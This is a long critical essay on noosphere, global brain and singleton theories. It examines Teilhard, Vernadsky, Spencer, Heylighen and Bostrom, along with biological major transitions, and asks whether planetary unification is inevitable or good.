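# Global Brain and Noosphere Theories: Is Planetary Unification Inevitable?

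## What the theories claim

Noosphere and global brain theories are about where evolution is heading. They start from the observation that life has grown by joining small things into larger ones: molecules into cells, cells into bodies, and bodies into societies. Human societies then grew from bands of hunters to kingdoms and nation-states. The theorists extend this series one step further and forecast a single whole the size of the planet.

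The theories differ on what a unified planet would be. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected a shared mind. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) he described "an envelope of thinking substance" growing around the Earth, above the layer of living things, and named it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used the same word for a new stage in the planet's geology. Both men included human thought and the technology that carries it in the noosphere.

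A global brain is the network of all people and their information technology, seen as one distributed system that thinks. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, an introduction by researchers who work on the idea, no person, organization or computer controls this network. The same researchers extend the comparison from the brain to the body, describing people and their tools, buildings and cars as a superorganism, an organism made up of other organisms. An ant colony is the usual example.

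The philosopher Nick Bostrom is concerned with power rather than thought. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order whose highest level has a single decision-making agency, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent powers, none able to control the rest.

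### Six separate claims

The forecast of a planetary whole bundles together six claims:

1. The units of life and of society have become larger and more tightly integrated.
2. Something drives this growth, so that it is more than a run of accidents.
3. The growth will continue until it takes in the whole planet.
4. This outcome is inevitable.
5. The result will be of a certain kind: a mind, a network, a government or an agent.
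6. The result will be good.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Imagine an island whose hundred villages became five chiefdoms over two centuries. The political units have grown, but a few convenient marriages between ruling families could account for that, without any general pressure to get larger. Now suppose there was such a pressure, because pirates raided the coast and large chiefdoms fought them off better than villages could. That pressure might still end at five chiefdoms, if each could already beat any pirate. Or the five might go on to merge, but not inevitably, because a quarrel at the right moment would have prevented it. Even if geography had made the merger certain, the islanders could end up with a king, an assembly or only a common market, and if they were bound to get a king, he could still be cruel.

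The theorists differ on whether unification is inevitable and whether it would be good. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, which is a much weaker claim than inevitability, and says it could be good, bad or neutral. Principia Cybernetica Web goes further, though with a hedge, saying it "seems likely" that something like a global brain "will necessarily evolve", whether people want it or not. The site also predicts that a global brain will ease conflict, create wealth and make people happier.

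### How single cells became animals

Much of the confidence in a next step comes from biology, where separate organisms have fused into larger ones. Biologists call this a major transition. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines it as an event in which individuals that used to live independently cooperate to form a higher-level individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book established the subject, gave the test that units that could replicate independently before the transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" after it (quoted in *Evolutionary Connectionism*).

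The distant ancestors of animals were single cells that fed and divided alone. At some point daughter cells stayed attached to the parent cell, and the resulting clump could divide its labour. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 1* that the lowest type of animal is "all stomach, all respiratory surface, all limb". A part can specialize in movement, and lose the power to absorb food, only if some other part feeds it. Specialization therefore makes the parts depend on one another, and Spencer thought this dependence made both an animal and a society into a living whole.

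The sharpest division of labour is between germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, and all the other cells, which die with the body. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next animal. Natural selection ought to remove a habit like that, and biologists explain its survival with Hamilton's rule, which states when selection favours helping siblings over having offspring:

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

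Here *b* is the number of extra siblings that the helper makes possible, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and each *r* is the helper's genetic relatedness to those siblings or offspring. All the cells in a body that grew from one cell are genetic copies of each other, so both values of *r* equal 1 and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*. A cell that gives up one descendant but makes two extra sister cells possible increases the number of copies of its genes.

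For this reason Bourke agrees with the biologist Jacobus Boomsma that conflict among cells played no part in the origin of multicellular life. They disagree about ants, bees and wasps, where Boomsma also gives conflict a minimal role. Bourke points out that insect colonies began as families, not clones, and that a daughter could gain by replacing the queen, so some conflict existed from the start.

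Even in a clone, cooperation is temporary. Cells make copying errors when they divide, and a mutant that multiplies faster than its neighbours can spread and harm the body. *Cancer across the tree of life* treats cancer as a breakdown of cooperation in which some cells cheat. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, examined two mechanisms that limit the damage. One is to begin every generation from a single cell. A cheating mutant that gets into the egg then produces a body made up entirely of cheats, which selection removes because it does badly. The other is to set the germ cells aside early. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does so after only four cell divisions, so mutations that arise later in the rest of its body are not passed to its offspring.

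Howe and colleagues then compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae to see whether these mechanisms go with greater complexity. Lineages that set their germ cells aside early had more cell types for their size, though this result came mostly from the animals. A strict single-cell start made no difference to the number of cells or cell types. Howe and colleagues could not tell whether early separation helps by reducing conflict or by making development more flexible. Some animals lack both mechanisms. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, often reproduces by budding off a many-celled miniature of itself, and its adult stem cells produce both germ cells and body cells. The common account that bodies became complex because they suppressed conflict among their parts therefore has partial support at best.

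A skin cell's sacrifice helps pass on its own genes because the body's cells are clones. People are not clones, so this reasoning does not apply to strangers. Unrelated organisms have united before. The complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, arose when one single-celled organism engulfed another. But those partners can no longer reproduce apart, whereas a person can leave one country and raise children in another. By the replication test, then, not even a nation-state is a completed transition, let alone the human species.

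The term "major transition" also has a looser sense. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* gives Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's own list of transitions, which ends with the passage from primate societies to human ones. Calling planetary unification "the next major transition" requires this looser sense, and much less of the biology applies to it. Even the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the most active defender of the global brain, concludes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that humanity is not yet a superorganism. His reasons are that people waver between solidarity and selfishness, and that any cooperative group has to protect itself against free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing.

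### From Spencer to Bostrom

The comparison of society to a body is ancient, but Spencer was the first to work it out in biological detail. In *The Social Organism* (1860) he listed four similarities. Societies and organisms both grow, become more complex as they grow, develop parts that depend on one another, and outlive the units that compose them. He also listed four differences, and thought the last was perhaps the most important. In an animal only a special tissue feels, whereas in a society every member does, and the community as a whole "has no corporate consciousness". Spencer thus rejected the shared mind that Teilhard would later base on the analogy. He argued that the parts of an animal should serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable, but that citizens have no such duty to society because it can be neither.

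Spencer expected political units to keep growing. Just as kings had ended the wars between feudal lords, he supposed in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 3* (1898), a "federation of the highest nations" might in time forbid wars among its members. But he did not forecast one humanity. He ranked peoples as higher and lower races, expected the higher to take the best land, and assumed that small, simple societies would survive in cold and barren places. He also denied that evolution has any general tendency toward improvement: "There is no uniform ascent from lower to higher".

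The noosphere came next. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) traces the word to conversations in Paris in 1924 between Vernadsky, Teilhard and the mathematician Édouard Le Roy. Teilhard later wrote that he had coined it himself. His main book on the subject, *The Phenomenon of Man*, was published in 1955, after his death.

The novelist H. G. Wells had meanwhile reached the idea of a world brain through a different argument. Wells (1938), in *World Brain*, observed that human communities were enlarging ever faster "towards a planetary limit". He thought machines had already unified the world, but people's ideas and schooling had fallen dangerously behind, leaving them vulnerable to dictators. His remedy was a permanent world encyclopaedia, with staff to keep it current and an education system to spread its contents. Nothing guaranteed that anyone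 would build it. Wells called it "an immense undertaking but not an impossible undertaking", and his book is a plea for funds and effort more than a prediction. He thought little of Spencer, whose defence of individualism he called "quasi-scientific".

The borrowing is easier to trace from the 1970s on, largely because Heylighen has recorded it. The Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin titled his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science* as a tribute to Teilhard. Turchin replaced Teilhard's theology with cybernetics, the study of control and communication, and introduced the metasystem transition, in which a new level of control emerges over a group of formerly separate systems. He predicted that humans would one day connect their nervous systems directly and form a "superbeing".

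Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. He took his comparison between society and an organism from the systems theorist James Grier Miller, who had listed the functions that any living system must perform. Like Teilhard, from whom he took the idea, Russell expected a higher consciousness to emerge, and he hoped that meditation would help bring it about. He also argued that a new level of organization might appear once there were enough parts, since a brain has about ten billion neurons and the world's population was heading toward ten billion people. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress added that the parts must also communicate fast enough, which the Internet now allowed. Heylighen dismisses the argument as a coarse analogy. The usual estimate for the brain has since risen to about 100 billion neurons,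 which puts the supposed threshold far out of humanity's reach, and the number of parts does not explain how or why they would organize themselves.

Heylighen joined Turchin's research project in 1990. In 1996 he and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which both Turchin and Russell joined. These writers had read one another, and many belonged to the same mailing list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent writers would be.

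In 2000, two writers who were not among that circle's founders argued that cooperation spreads to ever larger groups, up to the whole globe. *Nonzero*, by the American journalist Robert Wright, is based mainly on human history, and *Evolution's Arrow*, by the Australian evolutionary theorist John Stewart, mainly on a general account of how controllers come to manage groups. Bostrom first used the term "singleton" in this sense in informal remarks in 2002, which he wrote up in 2005. He cites Wright for the long historical trend from bands to states, so his agreement with Wright about that trend is not independent evidence for it.

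## Teilhard and Vernadsky: a thinking layer around the Earth

Teilhard started from the puzzle of how to classify human beings. Anatomically they are a minor branch of the primates, yet they have spread as widely as the reptiles or the mammals did, and Teilhard could foresee them wiping out or domesticating every other animal. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* he proposed that evolution had changed direction when humans appeared. Lineages had always spread apart until then, but the human ones were now coming together.

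### Why human lineages should converge

The argument rests on Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness. He judged a thing's complexity by how many parts it has, how tightly they are organized, and how many different links connect them. A heap of sand may have millions of grains, but it is less complex than a single cell because the grains barely affect one another. *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) quotes the law from *The Phenomenon of Man*: "a richer and better organized structure will correspond to the more developed consciousness". Teilhard's evidence came from animals, whose inner lives seemed to grow richer as their brains developed. He thought evolution never produces anything wholly new, so even molecules must have some trace of mind. He also thought a highly organized humanity should reach a higher consciousness than separate people can.

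The law does not show that humans will organize themselves in this way, so Teilhard needed a further argument. He wrote that before humans, each lineage specialized, its limbs turning into wings, hooves or digging tools, and then split into further lineages, so that life kept diverging. Animals formed large societies only within families, as in an ant hill or a beehive. Humans differ because they have what he called reflection, which means that they not only know, as animals do, but also know that they know. Reflective beings can plan and communicate, and Teilhard believed they were "under an irresistible compulsion" to draw together.

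In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, a line-by-line commentary on the essay, Clément Vidal (2021) reads this passage as an early account of cultural evolution. Genes pass from parents to children, but a farmer can copy a plough in an afternoon from a neighbour who belongs to another people. Culture can therefore make separate peoples more alike. This does not mean they must merge, a step Teilhard addressed only in a parenthesis about the biological advantage of cohesive groups.

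He relied more on the shape of the Earth. A growing population could keep spreading out on an endless plain, but on a sphere with no empty land left, people must press in on one another. In 1947 the population was growing fast, and transport and radio let each person affect others much farther away. Teilhard compared humanity to a star that heats up as it contracts, and expected closer contact to stimulate thought. He found unemployment reassuring, because machines that took over manual work freed people to use their brains. He expected the freed effort to go into research, which he thought was becoming humanity's main function. Vidal doubts that. The world had 8.8 million full-time researchers in 2018, or about 0.11 per cent of the population.

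Teilhard thought humanity already had the organs of a single body. Education serves as its heredity. A newborn is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago, but she inherits schools, libraries and laws. Machines serve as its limbs, and they form one system because every invention depends on others. Its brain consists of people linked by radio, television and electronic computers. Teilhard described "a single gigantic network girdling the earth", and some readers credit him with foreseeing the internet. Robert Wright has since used his ideas to interpret artificial intelligence.

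Teilhard saw one major difference between this brain and an ordinary one, which is that its units are people, who can think, unlike neurons. He therefore called the noosphere "a Brain of brains". He also conceded to his friend George Gaylord Simpson, an American palaeontologist who had defended the individual against the collective, that no superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared. His more modest examples of collective thought were the ideas of the atom and of evolution, which no one could have developed alone but which now benefit everyone. This is hard to dispute, but it does not answer Spencer's point that only the members of a society feel anything, because people can share an idea without forming a further mind that also has it.

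### Two blocks and a summit

Teilhard used the word "planetization" for the stage that humanity had entered, in which people had covered the Earth and were organizing themselves into one whole. He wrote that from the hunting bands to the empires, patches of humanity had repeatedly merged, broken apart and formed again on a larger scale. By 1947 "two great human blocks alone" confronted each other, and he thought it inevitable that "in one way or another" they would coalesce. Vidal takes the blocks to be those of the United States and the Soviet Union.

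They did not coalesce. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the world has many more independent states than in 1947. Teilhard could reply that he set no date and that his account of history included empires that broke apart before larger ones formed. But a forecast that allows any delay, any form of union and any number of break-ups is almost impossible to refute, so events that agree with it give it little support. Vidal thinks Teilhard was right that planetization would advance, since the world is much more globalized than it was. Trade and communication have become more global, but they can bind countries together while each keeps its own government.

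In the second half of his forecast, Teilhard argued that unity could not grow for ever, because "every cone has an apex", and that humanity would be complete only when its collective thought had a focal point. Reaching it "may yet take several million years". By using the image of a cone, he assumed what he needed to prove, since things can draw closer without ever meeting. Two dialects, for example, may become more alike every century and still remain separate. Vidal finds the cone too simple a model for living systems and does not believe that the noosphere is the end of evolution.

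In *The Phenomenon of Man* Teilhard called the summit Omega. The British biologist Peter Medawar quotes the main passages in his hostile 1961 review of the book, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*. Teilhard described Omega as a supreme consciousness that takes in the consciousness of every individual. Love joins individuals within it while leaving each one distinct, and Omega itself is "a distinct Center radiating at the core of a system of centers". It already exists and acts in the present. Teilhard came close to equating it with God, and in one place wrote "God-Omega".

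In the 1947 essay, Teilhard gives a reason for believing in something beyond the summit. The Earth will eventually die, and he thought people could not go on working if they knew that everything they achieved would perish. He concluded that consciousness must escape from time and space to a centre where whatever is irreplaceable survives. But people's need for something permanent is not evidence that it exists. Medawar opens his review with some of Teilhard's aphorisms, including the claim that "the best guarantee that a thing should happen" is that it seems vitally necessary to us.

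Teilhard denied that union would crush the individual. He wrote that lovers and members of a good team become more themselves together, and that the same should hold on the scale of the planet. He described humanity as moving "both freely and ineluctably" towards unity. He believed that one free person may go astray but that a great many, acting freely together, will always find the right way, though he did not explain why they would all choose the same one.

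### Vernadsky's geological version

Vernadsky came to the idea of the noosphere through the chemistry of the Earth's surface. Oldfield and Shaw (2006), in *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept*, trace the idea to his work in the 1920s on the biosphere, the zone of the planet that contains life. Vernadsky treated all organisms together as "living matter", which captures sunlight and turns it into chemical energy. Although a single microbe hardly affects the planet, living matter as a whole has altered the Earth's chemistry.

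Vernadsky saw human thought as a later force of the same sort. He called the effect of organisms' mental activity on the planet "cultural biogeochemical energy". Other species had always had some of this energy, but it became important only with humans. The biosphere began to turn into the noosphere only when people used science to organize their labour. Vernadsky compared this change to the appearance of green forests. He doubted that religion or philosophy could bring it about, and his theory, unlike Teilhard's, has no Omega.

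In Vernadsky's account, the noosphere is inevitable. He wrote in 1938 that the reshaping of the biosphere by scientific thought was "not an accidental phenomenon dependent on the will of humankind", because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had prepared it. Shortly before his death in 1945, with Hitler's armies in retreat, he added that "our democratic ideals are in unison with the elemental geological processes". Oldfield and Shaw report two objections by the scholar Georgy Levit. The first is that there is little evidence that evolution was bound to produce intelligence and science. The second is that Vernadsky generalized his principle from observations about how life moves atoms around the biosphere, which don't establish it as a universal law of nature.

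The more limited claim, that humans have become a geological force, has strong support. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) reports that people have altered more than half of the Earth's land surface and now move more than five times as much phosphorus as natural processes do. But a species can have this effect without being united. Two hundred competing countries that burn coal change the atmosphere as surely as a single country would. Vernadsky's noosphere is therefore easier to defend than Teilhard's, but it gives less support to a forecast of planetary unity.

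### Medawar, Simpson and the defence of Teilhard

Teilhard asked readers to take *The Phenomenon of Man* "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", and Medawar judged it as one. He accused Teilhard of cheating with words. Teilhard used "energy", "tension", "force", "impetus" and "dimension" as metaphors, but wrote as if they kept their scientific meanings. He described consciousness variously as a form of energy, a dimension, and a thing with mass. The comparison with a contracting star in the 1947 essay has the same fault, because gravity heats a ball of gas by compressing it, but no law of physics makes people think harder when they are crowded.

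Medawar's main example was radial energy. Teilhard divided energy into tangential energy, which is roughly what physicists study, and radial energy, which is spiritual and pulls things towards greater complexity and consciousness. In his theory, as the chemist Donald Gentner explains in *The Scientific Basis of Some Concepts of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, the total amount of radial energy rises as things draw together, which draws them closer still. Such a force would drive the universe towards unity. Medawar thought radial energy made sense only as "information content", the amount of instruction that an organism's genes carry. A fertilized human egg, for example, contains more complicated instructions than a bacterium. Medawar thought it a "silly" conceit to call this information consciousness.

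Teilhard proposed radial energy partly because he thought ordinary physics left no room for lasting progress. The second law of thermodynamics implies that disorder in a closed system tends to increase, and he believed that life increasingly escaped this law. Gentner replies that living things create order by using food or sunlight, and probably produce more disorder in their surroundings than they remove from themselves. An organism that could break the second law could live on the heat of the surrounding air, but no animal or plant survives for long in a warm room without food or light.

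Medawar also criticized Teilhard's "privileged axis", the idea that evolution has a main line leading through larger brains to humans, as "unsupported by scientific evidence". Teilhard set plants aside because they have no nervous systems, and was evasive about insects. Gentner adds that one could as easily rank species by mass, eyesight, speed or skill in flight, and that most biologists would see no objective reason to call any one of these trends the main one. Even if brains have grown in some lineages, it does not follow that evolution as a whole is heading for a larger mind. Medawar also rejected the idea that genetic evolution and human cultural history are episodes of one continuous process, an assumption that most forecasts of planetary unification share.

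Critics disagreed about how far Teilhard accepted natural selection. Medawar thought Teilhard accepted it up to a point, because he described evolution as a "billionfold trial and error". But Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, quotes him as giving genes a minor role in "the grand orthogenesis of everything living", in a review reproduced in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). Orthogenesis is the now-abandoned theory that lineages evolve along a set course. Teilhard tried to combine the two ideas in what he called "groping", or "directed chance", a process of trying everything in order to find everything. Gentner points out that a process that tries everything has no direction.

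According to Gentner, Simpson admired Teilhard but thought he had derived his system from his religious beliefs and not from the facts of nature. He called Teilhard "primarily a Christian mystic and only secondarily a scientist". A belief with a religious origin can still be true, but the criticism matters because Teilhard claimed to offer a scientific argument, and the biological evidence stops supporting that argument before it reaches Omega.

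Among Teilhard's defenders, the biologist Joseph Needham thought that most working scientists already shared Teilhard's general view of the universe. Julian Huxley, the evolutionary biologist who introduced the English edition, praised the book but could not accept its reconciliation of evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity. Grumett's *Teilhard de Chardin's Evolutionary Natural Theology* embraces the connection Simpson complained of, arguing that Teilhard's account of evolution cannot be separated from his theology. This preserves the unity of Teilhard's thought but means rejecting his claim to have written a purely scientific treatise.

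### Rebuilding the noosphere without Omega

Several recent writers have tried to keep the noosphere and replace the parts that Medawar attacked. Steinhart substitutes computation for consciousness. He measures an object's complexity by how much computing it takes to simulate it, and counts one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but not vice versa. More powerful computers are therefore more complex. This is clearer than Teilhard's law and doesn't attribute minds to molecules. But the link between complexity and computing power follows largely from the definitions, so it is not a discovery about evolution. The ranking also can't separate general-purpose computers, because any of them can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

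Vidal offers a causal argument instead. He draws on the cybernetic principle that an organism must be able to match the variety of the problems it faces, and on the theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it. If the environment becomes more complex, organisms need better models of it, and those without them die out. Natural selection would therefore favour intelligence in some places, but not in every lineage, since bacteria still flourish without brains. An organism could also model its surroundings without being conscious of them, and Vidal himself warns that Teilhard's law risks equating complexity with consciousness.

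Vidal discards orthogenesis, spiritual energy and the idea of a final summit, but keeps the planetary superorganism as a possible new level of organization. He is also wary of Teilhard's politics. Phrases such as "totalitarian mechanism" may have sounded milder in French, but fascists, Nazis and Stalinists all described society as an organism. Vidal notes that John Slattery has accused Teilhard of supporting racist eugenics, a charge that Teilhard scholars have disputed.

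The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2023), in *Reintroducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to modern evolutionary science*, is the most favourable to Teilhard. Wilson keeps almost all of the 1947 essay, including cultural evolution, the brain of brains and the merging of small societies into larger ones, but replaces Teilhard's mysterious attraction with competition between groups. Selfish people may do better than cooperative ones within a group, but groups whose members cooperate do better than those whose members don't. When a group finds ways to restrain its selfish members, competition with other groups favours whatever helps it work as a unit. Wilson also corrects Teilhard by pointing out that merging happened before humans existed, as when simpler cells combined to form the complex cell.

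Researchers can at least observe Wilson's driver, selection between groups. When Europeans first met the Nuer, a cattle-herding people in Africa, the Nuer were slowly replacing their neighbours, the Dinka. There is no evidence that either people knew this was happening. But how much selection between groups can explain is disputed. The post *David Sloan Wilson* (2016), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that there is very little evidence of it in nature. Wilson answers that it is now a legitimate explanation for evolutionary change and is especially strong in human culture.

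Even if Wilson is right, his mechanism does not easily explain how a planetary society would form. He writes that religions and nations have held larger societies together "always in the context of between-group competition at still larger scales", and a planetary society would have no rival. He also writes that evolution often benefits "us but not them", and that people who want a better result must work for it deliberately. He does not claim that such a society will form by itself, so he gives up the inevitability that Teilhard considered essential.

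Some supporters of this revival have ties to the global brain researchers. The Kacyra Family Foundation's Human Energy Project, which promotes the idea of the noosphere, funded the work behind Wilson's article, in which Wilson thanks Heylighen. Vidal has written about the global brain with Heylighen.

Frank and colleagues, who study life in the universe, build on Vernadsky and set aside Teilhard's version as theological. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on the scale of the planet and forms part of how the planet's systems work. They propose five properties for it:

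- The intelligence emerges from the interactions of many parts.
- Information flows through networks.
- That information means something to the system that uses it.
- The parts adapt to one another and to the whole.
- The system maintains the conditions for its own existence.

On this account, the Earth had some planetary intelligence before humans, because microbes and plants help regulate the atmosphere. Industrial civilization has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, since it damages the climate it depends on. Frank and colleagues call it an "immature technosphere" that is so far less intelligent, on the planetary scale, than the living world that preceded it. Teilhard, by contrast, expected more technology to bring more unity and more thought.

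They use a simple ratio to express the danger:

γ = (*S* × *P* × *N*) / (*B* × Δ*T*)

*S* is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, *P* is the carbon dioxide each person produces, *N* is the largest population the planet can support, *B* is the natural birth rate, and Δ*T* is the temperature change civilization can tolerate. When γ is greater than 1, people push the climate past the tolerable limit within a few generations. In one simulation of an Earth-like planet, the population fell by half within three centuries of the start of this phase. The model is highly simplified, but it illustrates how a civilization could cover a planet and then shrink before it became anything like a single mind.

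Frank and colleagues see early signs of planetary intelligence in the agreement to protect the ozone layer and in efforts to detect dangerous asteroids. In both cases governments and scientists act on knowledge about the whole Earth, though the decisions are still local. They argue that a mature planetary intelligence would not need a central authority, because local interactions can produce global order. Even a benevolent world dictator would arguably not qualify, since control would lie in one place.

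## Heylighen: a global brain without a controller

Heylighen tries to explain how order could spread across a planet with nobody in charge. He starts from Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, in which a new level of control appears. Turchin saw these transitions in both nervous systems and societies. A very simple animal pulls away from whatever hurts it. A dog can also learn to run at the sound of a whip, because its brain has a further level of control that changes which signals set off which reactions. Humans can deliberately revise the associations they have learned, and Turchin identified this still higher level of control with thought.

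Heylighen thinks a new level of control can be spread across a system and doesn't need a central controller. When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises, so some people switch to tea and some farmers plant more coffee, though nobody has ordered them to. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) treats the market as a distributed control system. A metasystem transition could therefore take place without a world government.

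### How selfish agents come to cooperate

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen assumes that agents (people, firms or animals) begin by caring only about themselves and their close kin. They try different actions, and those that obstruct others meet resistance. If a rabbit digs beside an ants' nest, the ants undo its work, so it digs somewhere else. Actions that happen to help others gain their support. An animal that flattens a path through tall grass makes crossing easier for the next animal, which flattens the path further. Heylighen calls the waste from obstruction "friction" and the gain from acting together "synergy". He expects trial and error to reduce friction and increase synergy without foresight or goodwill.

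In this example the field is a medium, a shared part of the environment through which the animals affect one another. Once the animals have made a network of trails across it, the trails guide their movements, and Heylighen then calls the medium a mediator. He sees the same development in the change from dirt tracks to highways with lanes and traffic lights. He expects the internet to follow, and to "not only facilitate, but direct, and eventually control" people's dealings with one another.

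Heylighen believes this account avoids the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argues that agents and their medium don't compete because they need different resources. But agents can still compete with one another through the medium. An animal improves a trail by walking on it, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. A trawler, however, gains by taking more fish from a shared sea, which leaves fewer for everyone else. Heylighen replies that unsustainable relations cannot last. That is true, but overfishing may end because the fish have died out.

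In 1995 Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell had proposed a different check on free riders. People who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's views, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete other groups, and better communication extends those rules to more people. Like Wilson's mechanism, this one depends on rival groups, which a planetary society would not have. Conformity could also make the network less intelligent. In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen argues that a global brain would be no smarter than one person if everyone made the same choices. Ants that never left the existing trails would starve when the food there ran out. His theory therefore requires people to agree about rules but disagree about much else, although the pressure to conform that he describes affects ideas as well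 as morals.

### Ants, wasps and Wikipedia

Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in a shared medium. An ant that finds food marks its route with scent, other ants follow the scent and add their own, and the most useful trails grow strongest. Heylighen calls this quantitative stigmergy, because the traces rank options that already exist. Google's PageRank similarly scores web pages by the links that lead to them, which millions of people have added for their own reasons. In qualitative stigmergy, the trace is something new for the next agent to work on, as when a wasp adds a cell to a half-built nest.

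Wikipedia is Heylighen's main human example. Suppose someone writes three sentences about a bridge, then a reader corrects the date and an engineer adds a paragraph about the arches. Neither contacts the first author, because seeing the unfinished article is enough to prompt them to contribute. The site keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a harmful change. If two editors keep reversing each other's work, a third may find wording that both accept. By 2010 the English version had more than 3 million articles.

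Wikipedia shows that strangers can build something huge and useful without a master plan, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without control. Heylighen wrote that contributors need no hierarchy or direct communication, but Wikipedia has many written rules, pages where editors argue about articles, and administrators who can lock a page or block a user. An encyclopaedia is also an easy case for cooperation because, as Heylighen notes, people do not use up information by sharing it. This is not true of land and oil, which countries have fought over.

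### A web that learns from its users

The connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen wanted web links to behave the same way. Bollen and Heylighen (1994) planned to start with a network of nouns, move on to passages of text, and perhaps finish with their project's own website.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the noun experiment twice in 1995 and described it in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996). They gave each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a collection of English texts its own web page. A visitor to the page for "mind" saw ten other nouns and clicked on the one most closely associated with it, which opened that noun's page, with ten more to choose from. Every possible link had a strength, small and random at first, and each page displayed its ten strongest links.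 Visitors could ask to see the next ten.

Three rules changed the strengths. If a visitor went from noun A to noun B and then to noun C, the program made these adjustments:

- **Frequency:** it added 1 to the link from A to B, and 1 to the link from B to C.
- **Transitivity:** it added 0.5 to the link from A to C, which the visitor had not used.
- **Symmetry:** it added 0.3 to each of the return links, from B to A and from C to B.

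Under transitivity, a visitor who went from "mind" to "thought" to "idea" also strengthened the direct link from "mind" to "idea". If that link rose into the top ten, later visitors could choose or ignore it. Transitivity and symmetry thus produced new links, which were then selected by how often visitors used them.

More than 600 people took part in each run, making about ten clicks each on average. The list for "mind" began with random words such as "table", "party" and "wife", but after 4,200 clicks across the whole network, its top words were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The second network formed nine clusters, including one for time, with "century", "evening" and "year". The clusters in the two networks overlapped by 76 per cent, although the runs had different visitors and different random starting strengths. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength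 through transitivity or symmetry before visitors began choosing them.

The method also had weaknesses. In the first run, almost every path led into one group of heavily linked nouns, so the links of nouns outside it developed little. Bollen and Heylighen reduced this problem in the second run by adding the symmetry rule, which created links back out of the group. Visitors also tended to click on words near the top of a list, so a word's early lead could grow. The similarity of the two final networks suggests that this did not matter much, but Bollen and Heylighen acknowledge that two runs are too few to settle the question.

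The experiment showed that a network can record its users' associations through simple local rules, without an editor. The network stored common knowledge that visitors already had, such as that minds have thoughts, and made it easier to follow, but it did not solve any problem that its users could not. Bollen and Heylighen also judged the clusters by whether they matched intuitive categories, which is far from a test of intelligence.

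To extend the method to the whole web, the owners of different servers would have needed to agree on how to share data about visitors' paths. By 2007 nobody had done this. In the FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen had mentioned an easier route, a central database of the browsing behaviour of millions of people, like those that search engines keep. He thought it fitted poorly with a self-organizing global brain and would probably be only a short-term solution. Web learning has since spread mainly in this centralized form. Search engines and online shops now learn from their users on an enormous scale, but companies own the databases and decide what ranks highly.

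### Passing problems through a network

Heylighen later led the Global Brain Institute at the Free University of Brussels, which set out to build a mathematical model of the global brain. The model's central idea is challenge propagation. A challenge is anything that prompts an agent to act, such as a problem, a question or an opportunity. Most research on problem-solving focuses on a single solver, whereas Heylighen's *Challenge Propagation* follows a challenge as it passes through many agents.

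Suppose a farmer's well runs dry. She tells a neighbour, who knows nothing about wells but passes the news to a cousin with a drilling business. The cousin gets a paying job, and so takes the neighbour's next tip more seriously. In the model, a link becomes stronger when the agent who receives a challenge through it benefits, so challenges should increasingly travel to those who can deal with them.

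Evo Busseniers, a researcher at the institute, turned the model into a computer simulation. According to the Global Brain Institute (2013), Busseniers varied features such as how fast the links learn and what share of challenges the agents pass on, and judged the results mainly by how much the network's distributed intelligence increased. These measurements cover only simulated agents, whose problems and rewards the programmer had specified.

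Heylighen presented the work in a 2014 talk, and *Towards a Global Brain* (2014) records the discussion that followed. One listener thought the simulation supported only "a relatively unproblematic assumption", that coordination brings benefits. Another asked about spam and false information. Heylighen answered that nobody benefits from spam, so the links that carry it would grow weaker. The simulation can show what happens if links follow real benefits, but it assumes that they do. On a real network, someone who receives a false cure for cancer may be grateful for it and trust the sender more.

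The institute also looked for practical uses. *The offer network protocol* (2016) proposes an online system to match what people offer with what they need. A baker may want her roof mended, while the roofer wants French lessons and the French teacher wants bread. No two of them can trade directly, but a program could arrange a three-way exchange. The protocol is a design for a future economy, and nobody has yet shown that it would work on a large scale.

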